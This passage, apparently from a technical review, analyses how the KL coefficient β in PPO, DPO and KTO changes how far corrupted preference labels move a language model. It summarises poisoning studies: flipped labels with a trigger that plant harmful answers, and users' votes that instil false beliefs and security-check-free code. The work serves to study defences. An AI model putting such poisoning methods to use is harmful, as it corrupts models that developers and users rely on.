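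Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in four rounds with resets. In each round, a learned reward model labeled newly generated answers. Harmfulness, as measured by a separate model, fell from −5.2 after the first round to −8.8, −10.2 and −11.1, where lower is safer. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7% to 99.7% and then 99.9%. The direction fits the formula, but the researchers hadn't shifted the rewards and had no run with a fixed reference policy for comparison. Because each round used new answers, better data may explain part of the improvement. After two rounds, the safety rate was too close to 100% to show whether the odds kept multiplying by a constant factor.

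Xu and colleagues also tested a gradual version with PPO, in which the reference policy follows a moving average of the trained model's weights. If each update moves the reference policy's log-probabilities a fraction a of the way towards the trained policy's, and the trained policy stays at the optimum for the current reference policy, the effective coefficient after k updates is β/(1 + ak). With a = 0.01, 300 updates weaken the regularization as much as four full rounds with resets. The formula is approximate because averaging weights is not the same as averaging log-probabilities.

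In their experiments, the moving average raised the share of introductory programming problems solved within five attempts from 42.3% to 44.4%, and the share of competition problems from 7.5% to 9.1%. On a dialogue task, it raised the score only from 0.716 to 0.718. They explain that a fixed reference policy can hold the model too close to its starting point on hard tasks. A developer whose rewards come from test programs, which raters cannot influence, has good reason to accept weaker regularization. With human ratings, the benefit in this experiment was tiny, and weaker regularization would let any shift in those ratings influence the model more.

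### Where β enters DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It minimizes the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(β × [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the loss for fitting a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. If many raters judge the same pair of responses, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the pair's log-odds from the reference model equals the log-odds of the raters' choices. A manipulation that moves the raters' log-odds by δ therefore moves the model's by δ/β, as in the formula for the optimal policy. But β takes effect while the model is learning from the labels, so a developer cannot fit the rewards first, inspect or clip them, and then choose β.

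The correspondence weakens when each pair has only one label, as is common. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely, so no finite change in log-odds minimizes it. β determines how soon the pair stops having much effect on training. The gradient has a factor σ(−βm), where m is the change in log-odds so far, and this factor drops to 1% when βm reaches 4.6. That happens at m = 46 for β = 0.1 and at m = 460 for β = 0.01. Both are enormous changes, so in practice the length of training and the influence of other examples determine the final model.

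DPO can also move probability to answers that nobody rated. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which the reference policy never produces the third and the only comparison has the first ranked above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the model gives the third answer 90%. The KL-regularized objective would keep the third answer at zero, because the reference policy never produces it. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers to each, DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23. A rater who falsely ranks one answer above another could therefore end up promoting a third that nobody rated.

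Reinforcing responses the model rarely produces depends less on chance under DPO than under PPO. PPO can reward a response only after the model has produced it, whereas DPO trains directly on any text that appears in a comparison.

In theory, neither method is always harder to manipulate. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who knows the whole training setup and adds false comparisons to produce a chosen policy. For KL-regularized training with a reward model, their bounds on the number of comparisons depend on β and on the distance between the chosen policy and the reference policy. The odds rule suggests why, since the required shift in reward is β times the desired change in log-odds. They also find that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than the two-stage method does, and that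 this difference grows the farther the attacker wants to move the model.

### Coefficients in published work

Slocum and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1. Ivison's settings fall within it, as do those in two studies of corrupted feedback, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025). Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. The last column shows what the formula predicts if misreporting raises a response's predicted win rate from 50% to 51%.

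| Work | Method | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| *REBEL* | Several algorithms, for summaries | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 0.0325 | 3.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 | 55 |

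The KTO entry is only a rough comparison, because KTO does not fit win rates. Ivison and colleagues chose 0.01 for DPO after also trying 0.1 and 0.001. Their two methods performed within about a point of each other on average, although the coefficients differed by a factor of five. Three passes over the data probably left the DPO model well short of the optimum for β = 0.01, with a higher effective coefficient. Otherwise, it would be 25 times as sensitive to a one-point change in win rate, which would be surprising.

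These settings come from research on openly available models, and commercial developers may use others. They are also all for training on preferences. In training on checkable answers, the reward scale is an arbitrary choice that can matter as much as β. Xu and colleagues gave a program 10 points for passing all tests and 0 otherwise. Without normalization, a β of 0.1 on that scale regularizes only as strongly as a β of 0.01 would with a maximum reward of 1. GRPO's normalization would remove this difference.

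A dishonest rater cannot change whether a program passes its tests, so weak regularization in that stage gives the rater no new way to influence the model. Training in that stage also does little to undo an earlier manipulation. If preference training comes first, the resulting model becomes the reference policy for the next stage, and rewarding correct answers does not change the odds between two equally correct ones. A preference for trams would therefore survive later mathematics training unless the model happened to generalize from one subject to the other.

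### Lower β with honest labels

Ivison and colleagues varied β while training a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO. With the smaller reward model, average performance over 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β fell. Performance held up better with the larger reward model, which gave its best results at a lower β. They link this to earlier work, including *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), which suggested that training is less likely to exploit the errors of larger reward models.

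This fits the formula if the larger model's errors are smaller. The loss from small errors is proportional to their variance divided by β, so halving the variance allows half the β at the same loss. But the experiment did not measure those errors, and no one manipulated the labels.

Unlike the other benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of another model, gave its highest scores at the lowest β tested. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so weaker regularization moved the trained model closer to those preferences. GPT-4's position resembles a successful manipulator's, although it was not lying. Its judgements had shaped the reward, and the model kept improving by GPT-4's standards while other qualities suffered.

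Longer training produced the same pattern. When Ivison and colleagues extended a run with the larger reward model from one pass over the prompts to three, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8k peaked after about one pass and performance on a test of precise instruction-following peaked after about half a pass. The idealized training formula predicts that longer training will resemble training with a smaller β, because both lower the effective coefficient. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2, which favored the same kinds of responses as the reward model, would have trained for too long.

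The same work allows a rough comparison between training and selection. The starting model solved 46% of the GSM8k problems. With the smaller reward model, best-of-16 solved 60.5% and PPO solved 53%. With the larger one, the figures were 67% and 58%. If the standard deviation of the rewards is about one point, best-of-16 moves the output as far as a β of roughly 0.5, so by the formula, PPO with a β of 0.05 or 0.0325 should increase the reward much more. Yet PPO improved accuracy less. This may be partly because its effective coefficient was higher. Best-of-16 also applied the reward model directly to the test problems, whereas PPO trained on other prompts and had to generalize. Stronger optimization may also have exploited errors in the reward model.

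### Lower β with corrupted labels

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO at different values of β, using about 42,500 comparisons meant to teach harmlessness. They reversed the label in 4% or 5% of the comparisons and added a fixed trigger to those prompts, so that the model would learn to give harmful answers when the trigger appeared. To measure the damage, they used a reward model trained on clean data to score answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger, and took the difference in scores.

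The damage was greater with lower β and with longer training. With 5% of the labels corrupted at random, the difference in ratings rose from 2.1 points after two passes over the data to 4.3 after five. With 4%, it rose from 0.4 to 3.0. Both results are in the direction the formula predicts, for the same reason as in Ivison's runs.

But the design made this outcome likely. The trigger appeared only in corrupted examples, so no honest label opposed the manipulation on those prompts. As in the cable-car example, a lower β then always helps the manipulator, so this sweep could not reveal the reversal that the formula predicts when honest raters clearly prefer another answer. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts counteracted the false ones, and the attack was much harder. It required corrupting about 25% of the data, even when the corrupted examples were selected for their influence.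 Varying β in that setting would have been the more informative test, but Pathmanathan and colleagues did not do so.

The rating difference is also weak evidence about the size of the effect. The formula predicts that halving β squares the factor by which a shift in reward multiplies the odds. Checking this requires a known shift, several values of β and the probabilities of particular answers, and none of these experiments combines all three. Ivison and colleagues varied β with honest labels. They used best-of-n only at n = 16, so their results also don't show how the effect of a fixed manipulation changes with n.

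Pathmanathan and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO at β = 0.1, with a random 10% of the labels corrupted. The corruption did similar damage under both methods, as expected if both approach the same optimum. But both could also have stopped short of it by a similar amount, so the result only weakly supports the formula.

### What ordinary users can change

Hillel and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in their KTO experiments and asked how much users can change a model with only prompts and votes. Their simulated attacker could vote on the model's own answers but could not write training answers. Most runs used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset.

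The researchers tried to make the model believe in an invented animal. Before training, it chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the form of the feedback. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a routine capability check would have missed the manipulation.

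An increase from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by 35. According to the formula, a reward shift of only 0.36 would produce this increase at β = 0.1. The same shift would move a win rate from 50% to 59%. This calculation expresses the result in the formula's terms but does not test the formula, because the experiment did not measure a reward shift and KTO does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

Free-form answers were much harder to change. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news without offering options, the model generally reverted to its earlier knowledge. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, only 16% of the answers contained the false claims. Code was the exception. After the standard training, the model left out a security check in 60% of its free-form programs.

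Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than adding a new claim. The odds rule suggests a similar explanation, since multiplying the odds by 35 turns 5% into 65% but one in a million into only 35 in a million. Presumably the model already wrote insecure code often enough for such an increase to matter, but too rarely described a nonexistent animal. When the researchers gave the attacker direct control over the training answers, 93% of free-form answers repeated the false claim, so rarity protected the model mainly against people who could only vote.

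The effect was much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on free-form answers, and conclude that the vulnerability is not specific to KTO. They matched the settings as closely as stable training allowed, but the gap between 11% and the 51–65% under KTO suggests that similar settings can correspond to quite different effective coefficients.

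Adding honest feedback on other subjects gave little protection. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers suspect that the ordinary examples don't cancel the false ones because they push the model in unrelated directions. Because the formula treats each prompt separately, it also implies that protection depends on how many honest raters have judged answers on the manipulated subject, not on the size of the rest of the dataset.
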